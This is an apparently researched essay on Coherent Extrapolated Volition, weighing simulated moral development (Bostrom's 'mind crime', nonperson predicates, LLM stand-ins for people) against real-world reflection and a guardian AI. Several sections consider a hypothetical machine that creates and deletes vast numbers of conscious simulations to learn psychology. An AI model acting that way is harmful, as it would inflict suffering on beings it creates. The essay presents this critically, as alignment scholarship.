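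Suppose each run includes 1,000 people enslaved for fifty years. A hundred runs would contain 5 million person-years of slavery, and repeating them under 243 combinations of conditions would bring the total to about 1.2 billion. By comparison, half a million people enslaved in the British colonies for fifty years would have lived through 25 million. The people in the simulation would experience all fifty years even if the computer finished each run in an hour.

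Bostrom calls this kind of harm "mind crime". He imagines a machine that creates trillions of conscious simulations to improve its understanding of psychology and sociology, exposes them to various stimuli, and destroys them when it can learn nothing more from them, as scientists do with lab rats. He compares this to genocide, and says the victims could far outnumber those of any genocide in history. He thinks mind crime is easy to overlook because people normally judge a computer by its effects on the outside world. He doesn't claim that creating conscious simulations is always wrong, since much depends on what their lives are like.

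### Predicting people without creating them

Readers asked about this so often that Yudkowsky answered it in the 2004 paper. He points out that he can imagine other people and roughly predict what they will do without creating new people in his head. No computer could predict people perfectly, because their lives depend partly on random quantum events. So he asks the machine only for "abstract properties of the outcome" that it can predict with confidence. For example, it might predict that nearly everyone would come to reject slavery, without predicting the conversation that changed a particular planter's mind.

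Requiring that the simulation not be sentient, meaning capable of feeling, may limit how accurately the machine can predict any one person. Yudkowsky accepts this drawback and hopes that the shared wishes of a whole population will still be predictable enough to act on.

A large population doesn't remove every error, though. If 80% of people would come to oppose some practice, and a simplified model predicts each person's answer with 70% accuracy, whether or not they would oppose it, the model will count 70% of the opponents and mistakenly count 30% of everyone else. Its estimate will be 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 62% opposition, whether it covers a thousand people or a billion. A designer who knows the error rate can recover the true figure by calculating (0.62 − 0.3) / (0.7 − 0.3) = 0.8. But measuring the error rate requires comparing the predictions with what people really came to believe,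 and nobody can do that for people who have "grown up farther" only in theory.

Yudkowsky worries that the restriction might bias the extrapolation, prevent it from starting, or block it on particular moral questions, such as what counts as a sentient simulation. To predict what people would decide about that, the machine has to model them thinking about their own consciousness, and a model that isn't conscious might get this wrong. He leaves the problem open and tells readers to ask him again in a year.

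The bias could also affect ordinary moral questions. A crude model can easily include a planter's calculations about the price of sugar, but it may miss what he feels when a man he once owned refuses to shake his hand. If self-interest is easier to model than shame, the simulated planter will change his mind less often than the real one would.

### A test for what is not a person

By December 2008 the problem worried Yudkowsky more. In *Nonperson Predicates*, he compares it to astronomy. Astronomers deduced that Neptune existed from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. Their best predictions of where Uranus should be came from modeling the solar system in detail, moment by moment. The best predictions of a human being may likewise come from a model so detailed that it is itself a person. If asked, it would say it was conscious for much the same reasons that a human does. A machine looking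 for the best model might try trillions of them, and each would die when the machine rejected it.

Yudkowsky proposed a test, which he called a nonperson predicate, that returns 0 for a computation that is definitely not a person and 1 for one that might be. The test may be overcautious and return 1 for a weather forecast, but it must never return 0 for a person. A test that always returned 1 would meet this requirement but be useless, because it would forbid every model. Yudkowsky hoped that simple tests could quickly clear most of the models a machine needs, leaving models of people as the difficult cases, but he admitted that he had no useful test.

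The test has to be extremely reliable. If a machine considers a trillion models that are people, and the test wrongly clears one in a million, it will let through a million people.

A reader asked why the machine couldn't solve this problem for itself. Yudkowsky answered that it would have to understand consciousness "without ever simulating anything conscious". Another reader pointed out that the designer only needs to forbid the machine from running a dangerous model, not from reasoning about it. Someone can know that a marble will settle at the bottom of a bowl without tracing its path, and a machine might prove general facts about what a forbidden model would do in the same way. This fits the 2004 idea of predicting abstract properties, but nobody knows of such a shortcut for predicting what a freed man would say to his former owner.

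People also disagree about what the test should detect. *Only What Is Alive Can Be Conscious* (Gardels, 2026) presents the neuroscientist Anil Seth's view that complex computation cannot give rise to consciousness. If Seth is right, a simulated slave would not feel anything.

Even then the simulation might wrong someone. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue in *Artificial Persons* (2026) that an AI could be a person without being sentient. They start from Rawls's political idea of a person as someone with the capacities for a sense of justice and a conception of the good, and claim that neither capacity requires feeling. A moral extrapolation has to model both, because it has to predict what people would come to think just and what they would want from life. A crude model might predict the results of someone's sense of justice without having one of its own, but the more fully a model can revise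 its views in response to reasons, the harder it is to maintain that it lacks one. A designer who made sure only that the simulation wasn't sentient could therefore still create people.

Being unsure whether simulated people could be harmed is not a good reason to go ahead until somebody proves there is a problem. *The Interests of Digital Minds* illustrates this with two pest exterminators who have sealed a building and are about to release the gas. One hears what might be knocking from inside, and the other says that since they can't be certain, they should start fumigating. In the example above, even a 1% chance that the simulated slaves are conscious would mean an expected 12 million years of slavery. Unlike the exterminators, who can easily open the door and look, the designer has no way to check and may have to accept a less accurate simulation instead.

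### Three levels of detail

The kind of model determines how much accuracy the designer gives up. Arbital's *Mindcrime* gives the example of an aeroplane, which a rough model might represent by only its shape, mass and engine power. An engineer needs a model that also simulates the air flowing over the wings, and as the predictions improve, the calculation looks more and more like a detailed simulation of a flight. Although a simulated aeroplane doesn't transport anyone, a simulated mind may really think.

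For a society, the designer can choose between three broad levels:

| Level | What the machine models | Moral learning it could reproduce | Harm it risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical trends | How opinions in a population have shifted | The continuation of changes already under way | None to simulated people, since there are none |
| Simplified agents | People with a few traits and rules, or characters played by a language model | Imitation, the effects of who meets whom, and perhaps the exchange of familiar arguments | Practically none for simple rules, uncertain for elaborate characters |
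| Full minds | Each person's memories, feelings and reasoning | Potentially all of it, including shame, friendship and ideas nobody has had yet | Possibly everything that can happen to a real person |

Granovetter's hundred people are the most basic kind of simplified agent. Each is a single number, so we can tell it isn't a person without a nonperson predicate. Simulating them can show how a movement spreads or fails, but none of them could discover a reason against slavery.

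Yudkowsky's own standard, a detailed model of each mind, is near the bottom of the table. He gave it in reply to a reader who asked whether CEV would instead extend the trends in past and present people's wishes. He allows less computationally demanding methods that approximate the same answer, partly because many fine details may only increase spread or be too peculiar to one person to affect what humanity agrees on. A designer has to decide how far down the table a method must be for its answers to be useful.

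### Extending trends from historical text

In *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built a system that does roughly what Yudkowsky's reader had in mind. They collected 38 gigabytes of text dated from 1221 to 2022 and used it to train a small and a large language model for each of nine centuries. The 18 models stand in for people of those times. They also wrote tests of whether an AI system can keep up with changing values, anticipate them, and influence people without holding back moral progress. They want to prevent AI from locking in today's moral mistakes, which is also one of Yudkowsky's reasons for extrapolating volition.

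Their method makes forecasts by extending the pattern of change from one century to the next. In a straight-line version, the next value is twice the latest value minus the one before it. If approval of some practice rose from 50% in one century to 60% in the next, the forecast would be 2 × 60 − 50 = 70%. Such a method might well have predicted, while Britain's slave trade was growing, that people there would accept the trade even more.

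In the test of anticipating later values, the best score was 31.7 out of 45, from a method that retrained the AI on each century's preferences without making a forecast. The best forecasting method scored 31.3 under the same type of training. Under another type, forecasting scored 29.5, compared with 23.3 without it. Qiu and colleagues call the results exploratory and say that their models of past people reflect historical trends in values only to a limited extent.

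The data is limited because nearly all the texts are in English and enslaved people had little chance to publish. Each century's model also began as Llama 3, a modern language model, so it may have kept some modern opinions despite its historical training.

Qiu and colleagues say they make no assumptions about the direction of moral progress, but their measure of progress gives more credit to values closer to those of later centuries. By that measure, even the invented society whose moral answers flip at random would count as making progress.

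Qiu and colleagues also acknowledge that extending trends may only amplify moral ideas people already have, and they suggest AI-assisted moral philosophy as a possible source of new ones. They say simulating social life from their data would be difficult because the texts lack notes on their social context. So the method harms nobody but leaves out most of what growing up together was supposed to add. Because it takes little computing, a designer could still use it to check a more detailed simulation, by asking why their results differ.

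### Language models as stand-ins for people

Language models can also play particular people, which makes them much more detailed than Granovetter's agents, though still simplified. For *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Joon Sung Park and colleagues (2024) had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 Americans about their lives for about two hours each. They then gave each transcript to a language model and asked it to answer as that person. On the General Social Survey, a long-running questionnaire about American opinion, the agents chose the same answers as the real people 69% of the time. The people themselves repeated only 81% of their answers two weeks later, so the agents matched the people's answers about 85% as well as the people did. Without the interviews, agents that knew only a person's age, gender, race and politics did 71% as well.

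A model can match most people's answers and still leave out the minority who disagree. If 95% of Britons accept the slave trade, a model that has everyone accept it will be right 95% of the time and contain no abolitionists. Researchers can detect this by checking whether the model's answers vary from person to person the way real answers do.

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) made that comparison in *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins*. They gave 19 new studies, covering 164 outcomes, to people and to their "twins", which were models based on each person's detailed answers to earlier questionnaires. The average correlation between a person's answers and their twin's was only about 0.2, and the twins' answers varied less than people's did. Adding personal information helped predict how people differed from one another, but barely improved predictions of their exact answers or of the population's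 average. The twins also matched educated, well-off and politically moderate people better than others. This weakens Yudkowsky's hope that populations will be easier to predict, at least with this method, because errors that most of the twins share don't cancel out.

The missing variety could matter a great deal in a moral simulation. One or two unusual people can set off a movement, and they are the people a language model is most likely to portray as ordinary.

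Models may also misrepresent what oppressed people would say. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2025), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, compared four language models with 3,200 people of 16 demographic identities. When the researchers asked a model to speak as a member of a group, its answers could be closer to what outsiders imagine that group would say than to what members say about themselves. A simulated slaveholder who talked to a slave played by such a model might hear only an outsider's idea of a slave, which he already has.

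Groups of simulated people have further problems. For *DEBATE*, Chuang and colleagues (2025) collected online discussions among about 2,800 Americans on 107 controversial topics, recording what people wrote and what they privately thought. When language models played the participants, their opinions converged more strongly than those of the human groups. Training the models on the human discussions made their behavior more like that of the human groups, but they still didn't change their minds as people did. A designer who used models without this training to simulate people growing up together might mistake the models' tendency to converge for the coherence that CEV is meant to find.

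Later models may do better on all these tests, but predicting survey answers is different from predicting moral change. Even if an agent reproduced every opinion a slaveholder held in 1780, it wouldn't show what he would think after fifty years among free black neighbours. Park and colleagues compared their agents with people over only two weeks, and the discussions in *DEBATE* lasted minutes.

Past moral changes can't easily fill this gap, because the models' training data includes accounts of them. A language model that plays a planter and becomes an abolitionist may only be repeating the history it was trained on. To test it fairly, researchers would need to use a model trained only on text from before the change, or predict a future change and wait to see whether it happens.

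### Whether a better answer would justify the suffering

If only full minds can show what a shared life teaches, someone might defend simulating them on the grounds that CEV could decide how billions of people live, and that a mistake could preserve a practice as bad as slavery for centuries. Yudkowsky acknowledges that someone might claim the future outweighs the deaths of a few trillion simulated people, but he thinks anyone who would balk at killing a million people with a nuclear weapon should balk at this too.

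Britons who called the slave trade a necessary evil also weighed other people's suffering against a large benefit. The designer has better motives, since the simulation is meant to end injustice rather than make money, but the people who suffer in it still wouldn't be the ones who benefit.

The benefit is uncertain as well. Simulated suffering is useful only if it improves the result. A slaveholder may live beside the people he owns for fifty simulated years and learn nothing, just as many real slaveholders learned nothing. Until the designer has tried reasoning, historical records and simpler models, nobody can say what the suffering would add to them.

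Humanity can't use CEV to decide which simulations to allow, because the machine would have to extrapolate people's wishes before it could determine what they would allow. Somebody has to write in a ban on harmful simulations beforehand. That seems to conflict with Yudkowsky's refusal to put a bill of rights into the starting procedure. He says that if he wrote down ten rights, he would get at least three wrong, though he admits that without them a selfish majority might let anyone with enough computing power create innocent sentient beings and torture them.

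A ban on sentient simulations is easier to defend than a bill of rights because it restricts only the method used to work out what people want, not what they may decide afterwards. An unnecessary ban will make the result somewhat less accurate, and people can lift it later, but if the ban was necessary and the designer left it out, no later decision can undo what happened to the simulated slaves.

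Consent might make a difference, but people who exist only in the simulation, including children born there, can't agree to enter it. A living person might volunteer to have a copy of their mind enslaved, but the copy would be the one who suffered, and it might soon change its mind. If the copy can leave whenever it likes, it won't learn what being trapped is like, but if the designer removes its memory of volunteering, it won't know it can leave. Consent is more plausible for milder experiences, such as arguing with opponents or working in a mixed team, where being free to leave doesn't defeat the purpose.

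The modeled slaveholder could also learn much of the lesson without new victims, from written testimony and from the memories of living people who have been enslaved or persecuted. The designer could ask those people's permission before giving him a memory. He might suffer from remembering it, and if he is sentient, he too has a claim not to be harmed. Even so, this would cause far less suffering than simulating a plantation.

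The main thing missing from those memories is experience of better societies, and a life in a Britain that treated black citizens as equals would be much less dangerous to simulate than a life in slavery. The people in it would still fall ill, quarrel and grieve, and the designer would have to decide what happened to them when the simulation ended. Saving them would at least be better than deleting them. A designer willing to create people at all could rely on existing memories for the worst experiences and simulate only lives that people would probably be glad to have.

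This would not cover every wrong. Chimpanzees can't describe their captivity, and future technology may allow kinds of oppression that nobody has experienced. The designer may have to rely on a cruder model for these cases and report the greater uncertainty as spread.

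## Leaving the experience to real people

A designer who can't safely simulate fifty years of shared life could let people live those years instead. The machine would prevent extinction, permanent tyranny and other irreversible disasters, but would otherwise leave people to go on meeting, arguing and changing their laws. A freed man could speak to his former owner himself, so nobody would have to predict what he would say. Later the machine could extrapolate again, starting from people who really had "grown up farther together".

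### The breathing space in the 2004 paper

Yudkowsky proposed part of this himself. Some possible futures depend on decisions that humanity hasn't made yet. When nobody can predict those decisions, he wants the machine to "leave options open, waiting for our decision". When a reader asked why humanity shouldn't improve itself instead of accepting an alien gift, he replied that the best plan he could imagine was to live under CEV, "not forever, but to give humanity a breathing space to grow up".

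The breathing space would end in direct voting. Yudkowsky thinks direct voting is a bad idea now because people's decisions often conflict with their volitions, as when Fred asks for the empty box. As people learn more and become wiser, these conflicts should become rarer, and their votes could gradually replace the extrapolation. Until then, a person's decision counts for something, but the horror their future self would predictably feel may count for more.

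He would also like the machine not to share its reasoning with people. "We should invent our own philosophies, not ask our extrapolated volitions," he writes. His concern is that people who relied on the machine might end up with no other way of answering a question. He imagines it acting through a few background rules that anyone could learn, without arranging every detail of people's lives. People would still have real quarrels and friendships under such a system, and the machine would use simulated ones only to help decide when to step in.

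But Yudkowsky leaves these arrangements out of the starting procedure. He regards them as guesses about what people might want, and thinks such guesses are harder to remove than to add. A designer who believes real experience is necessary would have to disagree and provide for it from the start, because people extrapolated by reasoning alone might not ask for it.

### The long reflection

The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill have proposed a much longer breathing space, which they call the long reflection. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord suggests that humanity should first make itself safe from extinction and permanent collapse, then take as long as it needs to work out what kind of future would be best, and only then build it. Most people wouldn't have to become philosophers, and ordinary life could go on. The main requirement is that nobody takes an irreversible step before the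 reflection ends, such as sending out probes to settle the galaxy under one religion's laws.

Reflection of this kind includes every sort of social experience, since the people are real. They would argue, bring up children, work together and try out new institutions. They would also be unusually safe, which Buchanan and Powell would expect to widen their concern for outsiders. A designer of simulations has to justify making the simulated people safe, but keeping real people safe is justified whatever its moral effects, because they have to stay alive to reflect.

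But someone has to enforce the ban on irreversible steps. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill calls this the lock-in paradox, because people may have to make some institutions permanent to stop any one set of values from becoming permanent. Whoever runs those institutions will have great influence over the reflection, and might be tempted to declare it finished once most people agree with them.

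### Blending views by taking part

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, wanted to avoid predicting improved selves. His first alternative to CEV would have combined people's current goals and beliefs. According to LessWrong's *Coherent Aggregated Volition*, he thought extrapolation distorts what a person wants and is highly uncertain, because an inconsistent person could develop in many ways and somebody would have to choose among the results.

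The word "aggregated" made people think of averaging, so in 2012 Goertzel introduced coherent blended volition. As LessWrong's *Coherent Blended Volition* explains, he borrowed the term "conceptual blend" from research on creativity, where it means a new idea that combines important features of older ones. Suppose half the families in a village want private fields and half want common grazing. An average might give each side half the land. In much of medieval Europe, villagers used something closer to a blend, in which each family farmed its own strips until the harvest and then everyone's animals grazed on the stubble.

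In Goertzel's proposal, the people who will live with a blend have to make it themselves, and each must agree that it captures enough of what they care about. His model is the workshops held in South Africa towards the end of apartheid, where political opponents imagined possible futures together in detail. Software would help people with opposing views talk at length, and these conversations would change them. Blended volition therefore provides some of the social experience that a reasoning-only procedure lacks, without simulating people.

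This would be hard to do with all of humanity. If eight billion people met in groups of ten, and each group sent one member to the next round, nine rounds would reduce them to a final group of eight. Ninety per cent of people would take part only in the first round, where they would meet nine others. They would learn everyone else's views only through a delegate or a summary.

A blend also starts from people's existing views and power. In 1780, British planters and abolitionists might have agreed on slavery with shorter hours and no whips, and both might have felt it captured enough of what they wanted. Enslaved people could have rejected it, but only if someone had invited them to take part and they could safely refuse. *Position* raises this problem for any system in which stakeholders negotiate the standards for an AI. If some of them hold bad values, the negotiation "risks endorsing those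 values through the procedure itself".

### A society inside the definition

Indirect normativity is Bostrom's name for telling a machine how to find out what to value, rather than specifying the values directly. CEV is one example. In *A formalization of indirect normativity*, Paul Christiano (2012) tried to give a precise version. His version begins with a mathematical description of one person's brain and of an ideal environment in which that person has an enormous amount of time and computing power. The person eventually writes down a utility function, which is a rule that scores possible outcomes, and the machine's goal is to make the real world score as highly as possible. The machine has to estimate what the person would write, but it doesn't have to run the whole process.

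Christiano claimed only that his goal was the first precise one that wouldn't "obviously lead to terrible consequences" if a machine pursued it without restrictions. He didn't consider it an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI.

Social experience is optional in this scheme. The person could think alone for a million years, or use the computers to create companions and found a society that deliberates on the person's behalf. "Had grown up farther together" then becomes something one person may choose, and the designer doesn't have to decide who meets whom. But the companions will depend on who chooses them. A planter might fill his ideal environment with other planters. And if the machine has to model the society in detail to estimate its conclusions, it may harm the people in it, as any other simulation might.

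*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem*, a blog essay, is sceptical of such schemes and describes the strategy as a "kicking of the can down the road". It also points out that Christiano starts by assuming consequentialism, the view that the rightness of an act depends on its outcomes. The person in the ideal environment might conclude after a million years that some acts are wrong whatever their results. They would then have to express this as a score for outcomes, so the designer has already influenced the answer by specifying its form.

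Christiano's proposal is therefore closer to simulation than the other two are. The long reflection and blended volition both depend on living people.

### Simulated and real experience compared

| | Simulating a shared life | Letting real people live it |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | People created for the simulation can't agree to it beforehand | Living people can accept or refuse many changes, but nobody chooses the society they are born into |
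| Harm | May create new victims, again in every run | Creates no extra people to suffer, but existing injustices continue |
| Speed | Fifty years might take an hour | Fifty years take fifty years |
| Reversibility | The designer can discard the result, but can't undo any suffering | People can correct many mistakes, but not deaths or a permanent loss of power |
| Control of conditions | The designer sets nearly everything | Governments, companies and families share control with whoever prevents disasters |

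The clearest advantage of real experience is consent. *Positive Alignment* distinguishes "consented guidance", in which people authorise an AI to help them live up to their own higher aims, from "technocratic imposition", in which someone else defines those aims. People living through a change can withdraw their permission halfway, when they see where it leads, but they can't do that if their consent was only predicted.

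*Positive Alignment* proposes that communities as well as individuals should keep the power to decide which goals an AI pursues for them. Giving communities this power is less reassuring, because a community may agree on something that some of its members hate. In Barbados in 1780, for example, the most powerful members of the community would have authorised an AI to help them grow sugar using slave labour.

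Real development is the gentler option only if the machine stops the worst abuses while people develop. If it had simply waited in 1780 for Britain to abolish slavery, the colonies would have kept hundreds of thousands of people enslaved for another half-century. Although the machine would not have caused this, it could have prevented it.

Reversibility gives a designer some reason to try real experience first. Yudkowsky writes that "initial dynamics should not start out having already taken one-way steps". He applies this to individual rights, arguing that people can move from a collective decision to a system where everyone gets their own wish, but can't move back. Similarly, it seems that people can still decide to run a simulation after thirty years of real development, but once a machine has rebuilt society based on a simulation, they can't return to the society that might have developed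 without it.

Control of the conditions is harder to compare, because even a machine that only prevents disasters needs a definition of disaster. Yudkowsky mentions the science fiction story *With Folded Hands*, in which robots protect people from death and distress without regard for their liberty. Such a machine would leave people very little to learn from each other. A narrower definition can also favor one group over another. For example, a machine that counted slave revolts as disasters and whipping as ordinary life would have preserved slavery by preventing revolts.

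A guardian may still be easier to build than full CEV, which Arbital recommends only to people who are "extremely confident" that they can align an AI on complicated targets. Preventing a nuclear war requires less understanding of human values than working out what everyone would want, but a guardian would need much more of it to tell a catastrophe from a justified revolution.

### What could go wrong while people reflect

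Real societies are path-dependent too, and nobody can rerun them to see what people would think today if the American Revolution had failed. Different countries provide some variety, as long as they don't all copy the richest one. This gives the guardian a reason to protect small societies and dissenting groups, even when most people would be glad to see them merge with everyone else.

People can also manipulate each other, and false ideas can spread without anyone planning it. *Position* cites research which found that falsehoods travelled farther and faster online than the truth, mainly because people, not automated accounts, shared them. A long reflection in such conditions might favour the most exciting ideas. The guardian could stop some obvious abuses, such as secret propaganda or threats against critics, and make accurate information easy to find. If it went much further, it would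 be deciding which opinions people ought to reach.

A more serious danger is that bad values become permanent before people have finished thinking. A government might use AI to watch every citizen, educate every child and suppress every rival, and its subjects might come to like living under it. The best response is to forbid making values permanent without forbidding the values. People could live under a strict religious law, for instance, if they could leave and if later generations could repeal it. MacAskill's paradox remains, because the rule against permanent laws would itself have to last.

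Yudkowsky thinks the extrapolated volition might go further in its first moments and impose a bill of rights "forever, even if we change our minds later". That might prevent terrible things, but it would also stop people from revising some rules in light of what they later learned. Permanence may be right for a ban on torture, but a permanent ban on whatever most people found disgusting in 1800 would have prohibited interracial marriage.

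Even safe and honest reflection might not end in agreement. Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill consider this in *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), written for Forethought, which researches the transition to advanced AI. They doubt that most people would converge on the correct moral view and then act on it, even with plenty of money and time. Some people may not be interested in finding out what is right. Others may reflect sincerely, but from such different starting points that they end up far apart. Moorhouse and MacAskill think bargains between people with different values are more promising, although these depend on nobody having enough power to ignore the rest.

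If they are right, a designer can't defend a long reflection by promising that everyone will agree at the end. It could still be worthwhile, since people might discover facts that change the question or find arrangements that suit several different views, as the medieval villagers did. Yudkowsky, who doesn't count on agreement about moral theory either, thinks humanity will have to find its answer "the hard way, by making the decision". On that view, some answers don't exist until people have lived and chosen, so a more accurate prediction wouldn't reveal them sooner.

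Some decisions can't wait for real people to have the experience. If an asteroid is due to hit in a month, people can't spend fifty years discussing whether to deflect it. But they don't need that discussion to want it deflected, so the designer may be able to treat such wishes differently.

### Dividing the work

A mixed procedure would use reasoning-only extrapolation for urgent wishes that nearly everyone shares, and leave contested questions to real development:

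1. Give a model of each living person the relevant facts and arguments, and time to consider them.
2. Act on a wish if delay would cause serious and irreversible harm, nearly everyone shares the wish, and people today would readily accept the explanation.
3. On other questions, stop anyone from making their own answer permanent.
4. Let people live, argue and experiment, then repeat the extrapolation with what they have become.

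*Position* recommends a similar division for today's AI systems. It proposes a fixed floor of competence, accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, with room for different values above it. CEV would need a different floor, because the slave trade was lawful in 1780. *Position* says that support for the rule of law doesn't imply that every existing law is just. The mixed procedure takes its floor from what informed people would want. That floor might have been better in 1780, but it is much harder to check.

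The machine should act if an engineered virus will otherwise kill a tenth of humanity within a year. Most people have never heard of the virus, so they have no wish about it yet. Once the procedure models them as knowing what the virus is and what it does, it will find that nearly all of them want it stopped. They don't need to grow up together first, because the wish follows from things they already care about, like staying alive and keeping their children alive. With eight billion people in danger, each day of delay would mean about 2.2 million deaths on average.

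The agreement covers the aim but only some of the means. Nearly everyone would accept destroying the laboratory samples. If the virus had already escaped, they might disagree about compulsory vaccination or closing borders. The machine could make a vaccine available at once and leave compulsion to governments. If voluntary measures were clearly going to fail, it would also have to extrapolate people's wishes about compulsion, and might find less agreement than it needed.

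Whether to abolish private property is a good example of a contested question. Yudkowsky mentions its abolition as something a better future might contain that would shock people today. Suppose 45% of the informed models favour abolition, 40% oppose it, and 15% are undecided or vary between runs. The models already take into account the relevant facts and arguments, including how earlier communes fared and whether machines could produce enough for everyone. But these can't show what people who grew up in a rich society without private property would come to want, because nobody has grown up in one.

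The machine would impose neither answer. Some communities could give up private property while others kept it, and the guardian would prevent either kind from conquering the other. After thirty years the procedure would run again. Testimony from people who chose to join the new communities would be weak evidence, since they already liked the idea. Their children's testimony would be better evidence, especially if the children had also lived elsewhere, although their parents would have raised them to approve.

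Even this arrangement isn't neutral. People can't really leave a commune unless they can take something with them or someone else will support them. A rule that guarantees each person a share when they leave recognises a kind of private property. If the guardian instead protects all existing ownership until people agree, communities that want to abolish private property may have no land to start on, and waiting favours people who already own things.

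Yudkowsky noticed a general form of this problem in 2004. He first proposed rules that limited what the machine could do without broad agreement, then worried that they would create too much inertia and leave people stuck with the programmers' first solution. He wanted a strong enough majority to be able to replace the whole procedure without compromising over it. The mixed procedure needs something similar, and probably also fixed dates for reviewing the question. Otherwise the 40% could keep the question open indefinitely by refusing every experiment.

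Slavery in 1780 would have been urgent and contested. If the procedure required nearly everyone to share a wish before acting on it, slaveholders could have blocked emancipation for as long as they disagreed. So the second step needs an exception that lets the machine prevent severe harm to people who clearly object to it, without wide agreement. The enslaved people's wish to be free was as easy to understand as Fred's wish for the diamond. The machine could have ended their slavery at once and left Britons and freed people to decide together who should own the land and how to share political power.

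Yudkowsky's rule that blocking an action should be easier than bringing one about gives this exception some support. A slaveholder could appeal to the same rule, since he also objects strongly and says emancipation will ruin him. The procedure can reject his appeal only by giving a person's objection to being owned more weight than an owner's objection to losing property. Almost everyone now accepts that ranking, but a designer working in 1780 would have had to build it into the procedure before most slaveholders agreed.
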